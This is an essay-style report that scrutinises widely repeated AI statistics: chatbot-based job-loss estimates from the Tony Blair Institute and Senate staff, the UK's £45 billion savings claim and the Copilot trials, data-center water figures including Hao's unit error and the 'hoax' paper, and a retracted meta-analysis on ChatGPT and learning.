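The ransomware paper's title page shows that two of its authors worked for Safe Security. After the paper was withdrawn, Techzine reported that the company was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. The title page mentions neither fact, and the paper contains no conflict-of-interest statement. It recommends that executives use automated, AI-driven estimates of cyber risk, with a footnote to an article on Safe Security's website.

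The 80% figure is wrong because of how the gangs were counted, and it would be just as wrong if a charity had paid for the work. Security companies hold much of the best data on attacks, so ignoring everything they publish would leave lawmakers knowing less. A commercial interest matters most when a study depends on judgments that the reader can't check. Nobody outside the project could see why FunkSec was labeled AI-enabled and Medusa wasn't, and each gang given that label made the threat look larger and a security company's products look more necessary. A reader who knew about the funding and the board seats would have had good reason to ask for the labeling rule before repeating the number.

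The authors' interest is easier to find in the NANDA report, though they don't present it as one. The report concludes that companies' AI tools fail mainly because the tools don't remember or learn, and it names NANDA among the frameworks that will help companies overcome this. The acknowledgments explain what NANDA builds. The only named reviewer, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of the four authors. A reviewer with no stake in NANDA might have asked why the report counted companies that never ran a pilot as failures.

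## Job losses estimated by asking a chatbot: two reports in Britain and the United States

Two prominent estimates of AI's effect on jobs started from a chatbot's answers, whereas the ransomware paper and the NANDA report at least started from real gangs and companies. In July 2024, former prime minister Tony Blair's think tank estimated how much British public-sector work AI could take over. In October 2025, Senate staff working for Bernie Sanders estimated how many American jobs it could eliminate. Blair was arguing for more AI and Sanders was warning about it, but both teams asked a language model to rate thousands of short task descriptions.

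### How a list of tasks becomes a number of jobs

Both teams took their tasks from O*NET, a US government-sponsored database that lists the tasks in close to a thousand occupations. They asked a model which tasks AI could do, combined the answers into a score for each occupation, and multiplied that score by the occupation's number of workers. Multiplying again by pay converts the result into a sum of money.

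In an invented occupation, claims clerk, 100,000 workers each earn £30,000 a year and split their week equally among ten tasks. When a researcher asks how much of the time on each task AI could save, the model's estimates are 80% for two tasks, 50% for three, 30% for two and nothing for the other three.

The researcher must then decide which tasks count as exposed. If AI has to save at least half the time a task takes, five tasks qualify and the job is 50% exposed. Lowering the cut-off to a quarter of the time makes the job 70% exposed, and raising it to three-quarters makes it 20% exposed. Only the cut-off changes, not the model's answers, but a journalist who mistakes exposure for job losses would report 50,000, 70,000 or 20,000 lost jobs.

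Adding up the time saved removes the need for the cut-off. The average saving across the ten tasks is 37%, equal to the working time of 37,000 clerks. Converting that into job losses requires further assumptions about how employers respond.

| Assumption | Jobs cut | Wages saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| All employers adopt AI and cut staff by the full amount of time saved | 37,000 | £1.11 billion |
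| Employers of half the clerks adopt it and do the same | 18,500 | £555 million |
| Employers of half the clerks adopt it and cut staff by a third of the time saved | about 6,200 | £185 million |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, and nothing in the task ratings helps a reader choose between them.

Estimates of this kind are older than chatbots. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and an algorithm extended the pattern to 702 occupations. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%. Another 19% of employment fell between 30% and 70%, so a 30% cut-off would have raised the figure to 66%. Frey and Osborne wrote that they weren't estimating how many jobs would disappear, but many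 people repeated the 47% as a forecast of job losses.

Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the calculation for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They got 9%, both for the United States and on average across 21 countries. They kept the 70% cut-off but used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks. People with the same job title often do different tasks, and many workers in "high-risk" occupations also did some that were hard to automate. The estimate fell from 47% to 9% because they looked at workers instead of job titles, not because of any change in what computers could do.

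### A fifth of public servants' time

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimated that AI, including robots and sensors as well as software, could partly automate more than 40% of the tasks British public servants do and save a fifth of their time. The institute assumed that in professions with severe staff shortages, such as nursing, the time saved would reduce unpaid overtime rather than jobs. Leaving those professions out reduced the saving to a sixth, worth £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after running costs. A government could keep the money by employing about a million fewer people, or spend it on frontline staff.

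A sixth of the £240 billion public-sector wage bill is £40 billion. So the institute reached £41 billion by counting practically every hour saved outside the shortage professions as pay saved, as in the first row of the table. It said openly that the figure applied "if AI were used to its fullest possible extent". If the government could turn only half of those hours into lower staffing, the saving would be about £20 billion before costs.

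The press got some of this wrong. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024), in Civil Service World, reported that 1.15 million jobs would go. The line below the headline gave the period as "two parliaments", which is ten years at most, while the article gave it as two decades.

Critics focused on the use of a chatbot. 404 Media's article *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* reported that the researchers had considered basing the estimate on expert interviews but decided it would be too hard. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the reporter that they "might as well be shaking at Magic 8 ball". PC Gamer (2024) quoted her as adding that prompting GPT-4 in two different ways doesn't make its answers reliable.

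The institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". Its researchers had written rules for classifying tasks and refined them on about 200 tasks, comparing GPT-4's answers with expert assessments and published experiments. They then applied the rules to all 19,281 tasks in the database. PC Gamer changed its headline to say that the institute had "trained its own version of ChatGPT", which is also misleading. The institute had used the word "trained", but meant that it had given an existing model written instructions.

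Bender's comparison to a Magic 8 ball goes too far, because GPT-4's answers depend on the question. It would seldom rate bathing a patient as easier to automate than typing up minutes. Her point about repeated prompting is stronger, because a second answer from the same model isn't a second piece of evidence. The researchers had described this kind of method as "a form of the wisdom of the crowd", arguing that a model's training text reflects what many people know. But averaging guesses works best when people guess independently and their errors cancel out, and people writing about AI and jobs have tended to repeat the same few forecasts, including the 47% figure.

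The institute also compared its results with an experiment. It estimated that AI would save management analysts 24.7% of their time and project management specialists 19.5%, which it called very close to what the experimenters had measured for similar tasks. This supports the ratings of those two professions, but both do desk work that suits a language model, so the match is little evidence for the ratings of prison officers or ambulance crews. The task descriptions were also American. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticizes most exposure indices for relying on O*NET and for treating everyone in an occupation as doing the same mix of tasks, the problem that Arntz and her colleagues had found in the 47% estimate.

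Some critics also misquoted the paper. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) attributed to Blair the claim that AI could do 40% of public-sector work. The paper estimated that AI could partly automate 40% of tasks, saving 20% of working time.

Four months later, *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), the institute's report on the wider economy, showed how much the last steps of the calculation matter. It estimated that AI could save almost a quarter of private-sector working time, equivalent to the output of 6 million workers. It then estimated that AI would ultimately displace 1 to 3 million jobs, with displacement peaking at 60,000 to 275,000 jobs a year, compared with the 450,000 jobs Britain loses in an average year. Its best guess for the peak rise in unemployment was in the low hundreds of thousands, because most displaced workers would find other work. A newspaper could accurately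 quote any of these figures in a headline about AI and jobs.

### The British government's £45 billion

In January 2025 the UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitizing public services would bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. Technology secretary Peter Kyle called the sum a "jackpot", and Prime Minister Keir Starmer said "we can make massive savings, £45 billion", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

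The £45 billion savings estimate appears to have come from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a government unit, rather than from Tony Blair's institute. The institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* had already claimed in May 2024 that AI could save up to £40 billion a year. But Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a letter in which AI minister Feryal Clark attributed the £45 billion estimate to CDDO. Officials had analyzed central government, the health service and the police, then scaled the results up to the whole public sector. CDDO was making such estimates before the Blair paper existed. In 2023 it judged that almost a third of civil service tasks were routine and that AI could automate them, but the National Audit Office (2024) pointed out that CDDO had not examined whether this was feasible or what it would cost.

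The Blair institute and the government were also connected through Laura Gilbert, who had run the government's AI incubator. She told a parliamentary committee in *Oral evidence* (2025) that she now led a program for the institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology while advising the technology department one day a week. She had moved in January 2025, the month the government's £45 billion savings estimate appeared, so her new job can't explain the figure. Blair probably helped make savings on this scale sound normal, but there is no documented link from his institute's paper to the estimate.

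The government's figure has similar weaknesses. About £36 billion of it comes from simplifying services and automating routine tasks, the cautious end of a range that went up to £72 billion. The rest is unclear. *Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (Dunton, 2025) reports that Clark's letter gave £6 billion for reducing fraud and error, while another minister gave £10 billion. Gilbert called the method "perfectly good" but "a guess".

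Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports that the news site Politico used a freedom of information request to get the estimates of how much work is routine at each grade. The estimates ran from 62% for the most junior staff to 0% for senior civil servants. The zero is hard to believe, because senior civil servants also answer emails and arrange meetings.

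None of this set a binding target. In *Public Sector* (2025), a written answer to parliament, Treasury minister Darren Jones said the £45 billion was not in that year's spending plans because it was "a long-term estimate". The plans instead required every department to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. The government has also set its civil service targets in money rather than headcount, as the Institute for Government had recommended. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote, *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists "hype" among the barriers to digital reform and gives the unsupported £45 billion as its example.

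### Nearly 100 million American jobs

Bernie Sanders is the ranking member (the senior minority member) of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In October 2025 his committee staff published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which predicted that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, more than 60% of the total, within ten years. It predicted that fast-food and counter work would lose 89% of its jobs, accounting 64% and truck driving 47%.

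The staff gave 15,638 O*NET tasks from 774 occupations to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. For each task, the model chose one of four answers about the next ten years: no automation, automation with a human in the loop, partial automation or full automation. The staff calculated a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They then describe "converting this score to a percentage of employees displaced", which they multiplied by the number of people employed in 2023.

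The staff never explain how they converted judgments about tasks into predictions about jobs. Suppose the model classified every task in an occupation as one that AI could do with a human in the loop. If the staff counted each of these tasks as half automated, they would predict that half the workers would lose their jobs. Someone else could reasonably argue that the tasks still need a human, and predict far fewer losses from the same answers.

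The calculation also doesn't separately account for how many employers would adopt the technology. The estimated loss for fast-food and counter workers is 3,310,372 jobs, which implies a workforce of about 3.7 million. If restaurants employing half of these workers automated to the full extent predicted and the rest didn't, the loss would be about 1.7 million. Cost alone might keep many small restaurants from buying the machines. The estimate is too uncertain to be given to the last digit.

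A year earlier, Indeed Hiring Lab (2024), the research arm of a job-listings company, had asked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, about more than 2,800 work skills. None came out as "very likely" to be replaced by generative AI soon. The two results don't contradict each other, since Indeed asked about generative AI replacing skills in the near future, whereas the Senate staff asked about any kind of automation replacing tasks over a decade. Still, a lawmaker could get a reassuring or alarming headline from a similar method by changing the question.

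The staff were candid about much of this. They labeled the tables "ChatGPT's prediction", acknowledged the chatbot's "inherent limitations" and wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen". They called the result "one potential future", in which companies push aggressively to replace workers. The press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, still mentions the "ChatGPT-based model" but omits the statement that no one knows exactly what will happen. It also changes the prediction to the more cautious-sounding "up to 97 million", although the staff had not calculated an upper limit.

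The staff were less careful with other people's estimates. The bank Goldman Sachs had written that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million jobs to automation, but the staff reported this as a prediction that 300 million full-time jobs would be lost worldwide. They also put companies' layoffs in a table next to the companies' statements about AI, which encourages readers to think AI caused the layoffs. For Walmart, the table lists 70,000 job cuts over five years, a period that began well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

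Sanders used the findings to argue for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large companies, worker seats on company boards, stronger unions, paid family leave and a ban on share buybacks, among other things. Most of these proposals don't depend on the 97 million figure. The case for paid family leave, for example, would be just as good if AI eliminated no jobs. But the right size and timing of a robot tax or larger unemployment insurance depend on how many people lose their jobs and when.

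US law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and the staff propose that companies also report when automation is the reason. Some companies would probably blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others would avoid mentioning it. Lawmakers would still learn more from these reports than from another round of task ratings.

### Time saved in the Copilot trials

While ministers were quoting the £45 billion, several British departments were giving staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The largest trial, described in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), involved 20,000 government employees over the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The UK government announced this as nearly two weeks a year and linked it to the £45 billion goal.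 A note at the end of the announcement explained that participants had estimated the savings themselves.

Taken at face value, 26 minutes is about 6% of a 7.4-hour day, far below the fifth that Blair's institute had estimated. The institute's estimate could still be right, because it assumed the fullest possible use of many kinds of AI, while the trial covered one product for three months. AI models have also improved a great deal since 2024. But the trial was the best evidence available about the tools departments were buying at the time.

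The tax authority, HMRC, used a stricter design with randomized groups and found a lower saving of about 12 minutes a day, according to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*. The 14-minute gap may be partly due to differences between the work of tax officials and other civil servants, so it doesn't show exactly how much people overstated their savings.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it. The comparison group can't correct for people's mistaken impressions of their own speed. Programmers in an experiment described later believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

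Even an accurate figure for time saved may exaggerate the benefit, because people may save time on work of little value, such as slides nobody needs. In a survey by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times.

The Department for Business and Trade also looked for gains in output. Its evaluation found that Copilot saved time but did not measurably raise productivity, according to City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*. The evaluation could have missed a modest gain, because a policy department has no countable output like letters per day.

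Minutes also don't easily become savings in practice. If each person in a team of ten saves 26 minutes a day, the total is a little over half of one person's day, but it is scattered across everybody's emails and meetings. A manager can't cut half a post from that without reorganizing the work. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs parliament's Public Accounts Committee, asked the civil service's chief operating officer in a letter, *AI efficiencies* (2026), how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes. He thought it more important to ask how time saved would turn into benefits, and whether they would exceed the cost of licenses, training and security. Bowie (2026) reported in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* that by July 2026 the civil service's use of AI was still "far patchier" than ministers' rhetoric.

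### Employment in exposed occupations

Payroll records can show whether employment is falling in the occupations estimated to be most exposed to AI. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. There was no similar fall for older workers in the same occupations.

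AI could plausibly cause that pattern. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* notes that less experienced workers often gain most from AI, which may let firms maintain their output with fewer new hires. Such firms would lay nobody off, so the damage would appear first among people looking for their first job. But the study compared occupations, not randomly chosen firms with and without AI. Software companies, for example, had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of those changes.

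Danish evidence from the same year was more reassuring. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but the economists found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The studies cover different countries and slightly different periods, so both could be right.

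Together, these analyses make it unlikely that AI had caused mass job losses by the middle of 2025, but they leave open whether it was already making it harder for young Americans to find office work. They can't show whether the Senate staff's prediction for 2035 will come true. They also don't cover the AI agents of 2026, which can finish much longer tasks than the chatbots these workers were using. A lawmaker deciding on unemployment insurance today would need the same analyses repeated with this year's payroll data.

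The Stanford study also shows that exposure ratings are useful for choosing which occupations to compare, because the choice then doesn't depend on knowing where jobs have disappeared. A labor ministry could similarly use the ratings to choose which occupations to monitor each month or where to offer retraining first. For these purposes, the ranking of occupations matters more than the percentages, and an error in one occupation does limited harm.

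Better data can also improve the ratings. In June 2025, researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and two government bodies used a survey of how British public servants spend their day to estimate that generative AI could support about 41% of their working time, according to Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. The similarity to the Blair paper's 40% is a coincidence, because that figure is the share of tasks that AI could partly automate. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, went further in a pilot study by turning O*NET tasks into tests and giving them to a representative sample of British workers under controlled conditions, so that estimates for the whole economy could be based on people's performance instead of a model's guess.

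## Water use by data centers: a unit error, an outdated estimate and a misleading rebuttal

Utilities meter the water they sell, so claims about AI's water use ought to be easier to check than forecasts of job losses. Yet two of the most widely repeated figures, one for a planned data center in Chile and the other for writing an email with a chatbot, were far too high. A think tank then called the whole issue a hoax. Its national figures were mostly right, but they couldn't support what it wanted states to do.

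### A thousand times a town's water

In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao described the fight over a data center that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in the Santiago area. She wrote that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population.

Google had told the Chilean government that the data center could use 169 liters of drinking water a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year. A government document listed the residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 "litros", which would make the data center's potential use 1,045 times as large. But the document had the wrong unit, as Hao (2025) explained in a correction that December. Its figures were in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters, so the residents had used 5.10 billion liters and the ratio was 1.045.

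Dividing the figure by the population would have exposed the error. Shared among 88,000 people over 365 days, 5,097,946 liters is 0.16 liters per person per day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. The correct unit gives 159 liters. Looking up the source, which would have exposed South Africa's invented references, would only have confirmed the wrong number here. Because the check needs only division, Andy Masley, a blogger who doesn't claim to be an expert, could do the calculation in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025). He also pointed out that the average Chilean buys about 180 liters a day. Hao thanked him, corrected the book and accepted that she should have tested the document's numbers.

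The corrected ratio still rests on the assumption that the data center would draw 169 liters a second all year, the most Google would have been allowed. Masley estimated normal use from Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, which had a permit for the same maximum but used about a fifth of it. He rounded this up to a million gallons a day, or 1.39 billion liters a year at about 3.8 liters per US gallon (his post gives 1.77 billion because of an arithmetic error).

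| Data center's use | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, all year | Residents' use, in the wrong unit | 1,045 |
| Maximum, all year | Residents' use | 1.045 |
| Masley's estimate of normal use | Residents' use | 0.27 |
| Masley's estimate of normal use | All water sold by the local system, which serves about 650,000 people | 0.03 |

Masley's own figure for the third ratio was 0.22, apparently from slightly different inputs. Hao kept the maximum because experts don't agree on how much to reduce it and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Her wording, that the data center "could use" this much, is accurate. The maximum is the right figure for judging whether the pipes could carry enough water on the day of highest demand, but estimates of how much water the area would lose in a year should be based on normal use.

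Masley's discount is also less certain than it looks. *Thirst for Data*, a University of Colorado paper on state water laws by Anderson and Stellato, reports that Google's data centers in The Dalles used about 550 million gallons in 2025. That is twice the amount Masley started from, and it would raise the third ratio to about 0.4. Nobody will be able to measure the true figure for Cerrillos because, WIRED reported, Google dropped the project after a court told it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer.

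### Water withdrawn and water consumed

Hao's second correction changed "consume" to "use" in the book's statement that AI could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, had projected that amount as withdrawals, meaning water taken from a river, lake or aquifer. Their projection for consumption, the part that doesn't go back, usually because it evaporates, was about a tenth as large. Most of the difference comes from power plants, which can take in large amounts of river water for cooling and return nearly all of it. Only about 2.5% of the projected withdrawals would take place at data centers.

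Confusing water withdrawal with consumption may also explain a more recent headline. Amir (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, put those states' consumption at 10.4 million acre-feet. Anderson and Stellato put the water consumed in generating electricity for all US data centers in 2023 at about 650,000 acre-feet, a sixteenth as much. US power plants withdraw about 14 times as much water per kilowatt-hour as they consume, so this confusion would account for most of the gap, though there could be another explanation.

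### A bottle of water per email

Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, and a co-author of the "Thirsty" paper, gave an early estimate in The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023). He said ChatGPT needed a 500-milliliter bottle of water for a conversation of roughly 20 to 50 questions and answers. In the current version of the paper, the estimate is 10 to 50 medium-length responses per bottle, depending on when and where the model runs.

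The calculation starts from energy. Li and colleagues assumed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used 0.004 kilowatt-hours of server energy per response. For each kilowatt-hour, Microsoft's US data centers evaporated an average of 0.55 liters on site, and power plants consumed 3.142 liters. The data centers also needed 1.17 kilowatt-hours from the grid for every one that reached a server. The water per response, in liters, was therefore:

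0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.0169

The estimate works out to 16.9 milliliters of water per response, or about 30 responses per half-liter bottle, and only 2.2 milliliters of that evaporated at the data center. The total ranged from 7.6 milliliters in Texas to 47.5 in Washington State, where hydroelectric dams supply much of the power and the method counts evaporation from their reservoirs. Masley objects that the reservoir water would evaporate whether or not anyone used a chatbot.

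In September 2024, *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, by Verma and Tan in The Washington Post, reported a new estimate that Ren had calculated for the later model GPT-4. The estimate was 519 milliliters for a single 100-word email, the figure that Fortune repeated. That was 30 times the estimate for a medium-length GPT-3 response, even though the email was shorter.

The increase came from the energy estimate. Masley's *I might have found the specific way* points out that the Post assumed 140 watt-hours per email, compared with 4 per response in the paper. GPT-4's servers drew about 10 kilowatts, so at the Post's figure one email would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, but each server handled many users at once and answered within seconds. As in Cerrillos, a simple division would have shown that something was wrong.

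Ren now says in Sentient Media's *Everyone’s Talking About ChatGPT’s Water Use* that the figure "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". He had based it on an energy estimate from EcoLogits, an organization that tracks AI's energy use. EcoLogits' calculator now gives about 6 milliliters of water for an email. Ren's 2026 estimate for an average chatbot reply is about 15 milliliters, of which about 5 are used in the data center.

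Ren calls the 2024 figure the best available at the time, while Masley thinks it was 50 to 250 times too high when it appeared. The server check suggests that Masley is right about a large error, though his exact range is guesswork. But OpenAI had published almost nothing Ren could have used instead. AI systems have become more efficient, so nobody can say how much of the fall from 519 to 15 is a correction and how much comes from greater efficiency. In June 2026, Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* still used the bottle figure in its headline.

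Some lower figures exclude the water used by power plants. Google's figure of 0.26 milliliters for a typical prompt to its Gemini chatbot covers only on-site water, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes. Ren criticized Google for this, according to University of Maine at Augusta's *Companies Update Numbers on AI's Environmental Impact*. Comparing 0.26 with 519 milliliters would suggest a 2,000-fold improvement, but part of the gap exists because the two figures count different things.

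Experts disagree about whether electricity-related water belongs in the total. Jonathan Koomey, who has co-written research on data centers' water use, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks it doesn't, because few people count it for other industries. But the amount is too large to ignore. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes an analysis of 472 large US sites that attributed about three-quarters of their operational water to power generation. Reporting on-site and electricity-related water separately would avoid the argument and be more useful, because the power plant may be in a different river basin from the data center.

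### The "hoax" paper

In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI policies, made the opposite claim. In *The Data Center Water Use Hoax*, Mahmood and Salvador (2026) wrote that all US data centers together account for less than 0.5% of the country's freshwater use, consuming at most 580 million gallons a day out of 132 billion. That share is about right. The 580 million appears to cover only electricity-related water, but adding on-site water raises the share from 0.44% to just 0.47%.

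The percentage is small partly because the denominator includes farms, and irrigation accounts for about half of US freshwater consumption. Data centers mostly buy treated water from public systems. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Ren also co-wrote, projects that data centers' on-site use could reach 4% to 7% of consumption in those systems by 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* puts direct use at about 2% of US water consumption, but direct use would be under 0.04% of Mahmood and Salvador's 132 billion gallons a day. A different denominator may also explain this discrepancy.

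National percentages don't show how data centers affect a dry local basin, because, as Han and colleagues write, data centers have no "national reservoir" to draw on. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites an estimate that the West and Southwest have about 20% of US servers but around 70% of the industry's water footprint when weighted by local scarcity. Google's data centers accounted for nearly 40% of water consumption in The Dalles, a small, drought-prone town, in 2025. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, which might have used up the county's entire surplus.

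Annual totals also don't show how much water is used on the hottest days. Suppose a town uses an average of 5 million gallons a day and 9 million on its hottest day, and its waterworks can supply 10 million a day. A new data center that averages 0.3 million gallons a day would add only 6% to the town's yearly use. But Han and colleagues found that data centers' peak use is often six times their average. If that were true of this one, it would need 1.8 million gallons on the hottest day, and the town would be 0.8 million gallons short.

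Mahmood and Salvador compare data centers with golf courses, which use about 32 times as much water in Maricopa County, Arizona. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, has made a similar comparison. The difference is a good reason for the county to look at golf first if it wants to save water, but it doesn't show whether a particular utility has enough spare capacity in July for another large customer.

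They also write that AI infrastructure hasn't raised water prices anywhere in America. They cite Masley, whom they call an expert and who had looked for cases and found none. Anyone could repeat his division for Cerrillos, but checking that AI infrastructure has never raised water prices requires a systematic search of water rates and contracts, and many of the contracts are secret.

The paper is right that data center companies sometimes pay for local improvements. Microsoft agreed to put over $40 million into wastewater works in Goodyear, Arizona. Towns get such terms partly because they can refuse permission, but Mahmood and Salvador want states to exempt qualifying data centers from "local discretionary denial". The conditions they suggest cover electricity costs, noise and the use of the site for AI, but not water. A national share below 0.5% is a fair argument against a national ban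 on water grounds, but not a reason for Newton County to give up its right to refuse a data center.

### Gallons in campaigns and state laws

In late 2025, more than 230 environmental groups sent Congress a letter warning about Americans' "water security", and five senators wrote to the administration about "increasing burdens on water supplies". The passages from these letters quoted in WIRED and in Mahmood and Salvador contain no numbers.

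Numbers were more prominent in state debates. In February 2026 James Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, told voters that a data center "sucks up 500,000 gallons of water a day". Putterman (2026), in *Fact-checking Florida governor candidate James Fishback on AI data center water*, found this plausible and added that large AI data centers use up to 5 million gallons a day.

Later data suggest that both figures are high for a typical site. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) collected records for 65 data centers from Google, Microsoft and a scientific paper. The median was 121,000 gallons a day, the average 436,000 and the highest 3.9 million, according to ECOticias' *Heather Cooley y Morgan Shimabuku compararon el gasto de agua de los* (2026). The average is much higher than the median because a few sites use far more than the rest. The sample isn't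 random, since it includes only sites with published records. The figures are also daily averages over a year, so they don't show peak demand, which may reach 8 million gallons a day at some planned sites.

The choice of figure matters because state laws set thresholds in gallons. Florida's new law imposes extra permit requirements on large data centers whose operators request an average of at least 100,000 gallons a day. Minnesota's permit conditions apply above 100 million gallons a year, or about 274,000 a day. A data center at Cooley and Shimabuku's median would be over Florida's threshold and well under Minnesota's. A legislator who believed 5 million gallons a day was typical might think Minnesota's threshold covered almost every data center.

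Dozens of cities and counties have also imposed moratoriums on data centers, and legislators in at least 11 states have introduced moratorium bills, according to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). Better water figures wouldn't necessarily have changed these decisions. In Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint*, Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy center at Arizona State University, says concerns about water are largely a "substitute" for concerns about the industry itself.

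Legislators could also do harm by considering only on-site water use. Virginia lawmakers moved in June to restrict the most water-intensive cooling. Data centers generally need more electricity without evaporative cooling, and one company's figures for its Louisiana sites suggest that it cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% at summer peaks. A restriction could therefore be a mistake where electricity is scarcer than water, though it makes sense where water is scarcer.

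### Disclosures that could settle a local dispute

A town deciding whether to approve a data center needs to know how much water the center will use on the hottest day, at opening and at full size, and to compare that with the utility's spare capacity. To judge the effect on a river or aquifer, it needs yearly withdrawals and consumption from each source. Consumption matters more for data centers than for most customers because they evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with 12% for other users of public systems. The town also needs to know how much of the water is drinkable, how much is treated wastewater, and who will pay for new pipes. ITIF, a think tank that favors building more data centers, recommends disclosing nearly all of this in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, which suggests that disclosure rules could win support from both supporters and opponents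 of data centers.

Much of the evidence in this debate is public only because someone forced its release. The city of The Dalles fought a long court case against The Oregonian newspaper to keep Google's water use private as a "trade secret". After the case, Google began publishing its data centers' water use every year. Masley uses figures from The Dalles to argue that data centers use far less water than their permits allow, while Anderson and Stellato cite the town as an example of the strain data centers can cause.

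States are only beginning to require such figures. Governors in Virginia, New Jersey and California vetoed earlier reporting bills. ITIF describes an Illinois bill, SB 2181, as already requiring annual reports, but its own endnote lists the bill as "introduced", and Anderson and Stellato list it as failed. As of June 2026, a California bill would have required companies to estimate, under penalty of perjury, their water use for the maximum day, the maximum month and an average year, and a New Jersey bill that included peak daily use was awaiting the governor's signature.

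Utah has gone further by requiring operators of new large data centers to report their expected yearly withdrawals before construction and their actual withdrawals afterward. The state will publish the figures for each site, which would let a town see how far earlier forecasts were from actual use. Hao and Masley had to argue about this without such figures. But the law's annual totals won't show how much water a site withdraws on its peak day, and the fine for failing to report is at most $100 a day.

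## A retracted study of ChatGPT and learning, and what evidence hierarchies can do

People asking whether ChatGPT helps students learn had plenty of data, unlike towns debating data centers, which often had too few figures because companies kept them secret. Within two and a half years of the chatbot's release, researchers had published dozens of experiments, and two authors had combined 51 of them in a meta-analysis that found a very large average effect. Many rankings of evidence put meta-analyses at the top. The journal retracted this one almost a year later, after readers had opened it nearly half a million times.

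### The meta-analysis and its readers

Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published the meta-analysis in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a journal from the publisher of *Nature*. They looked for studies from November 2022 to February 2025 that compared students who used ChatGPT with students who didn't. They accepted randomized trials and quasi-experiments, in which students aren't assigned to groups at random, often because the study compares two existing classes. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) reproduces their selection rules, which required a control group, usable statistics and publication in English, but set no minimum standard of quality.

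Because the studies used different tests, Wang and Fan converted the results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. If the SD on a test is 10 points, a group that scores 5 points higher than another is 0.5 SD ahead. Their statistic, Hedges' g, is this difference in SDs, adjusted slightly for small samples. They reported a g of 0.867 for learning performance, 0.456 for students' perceptions of learning and 0.457 for higher-order thinking. A gain of 0.867 would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 80% of classmates. Lawson and colleagues point out that this would make ChatGPT more effective than software designed solely for tutoring.

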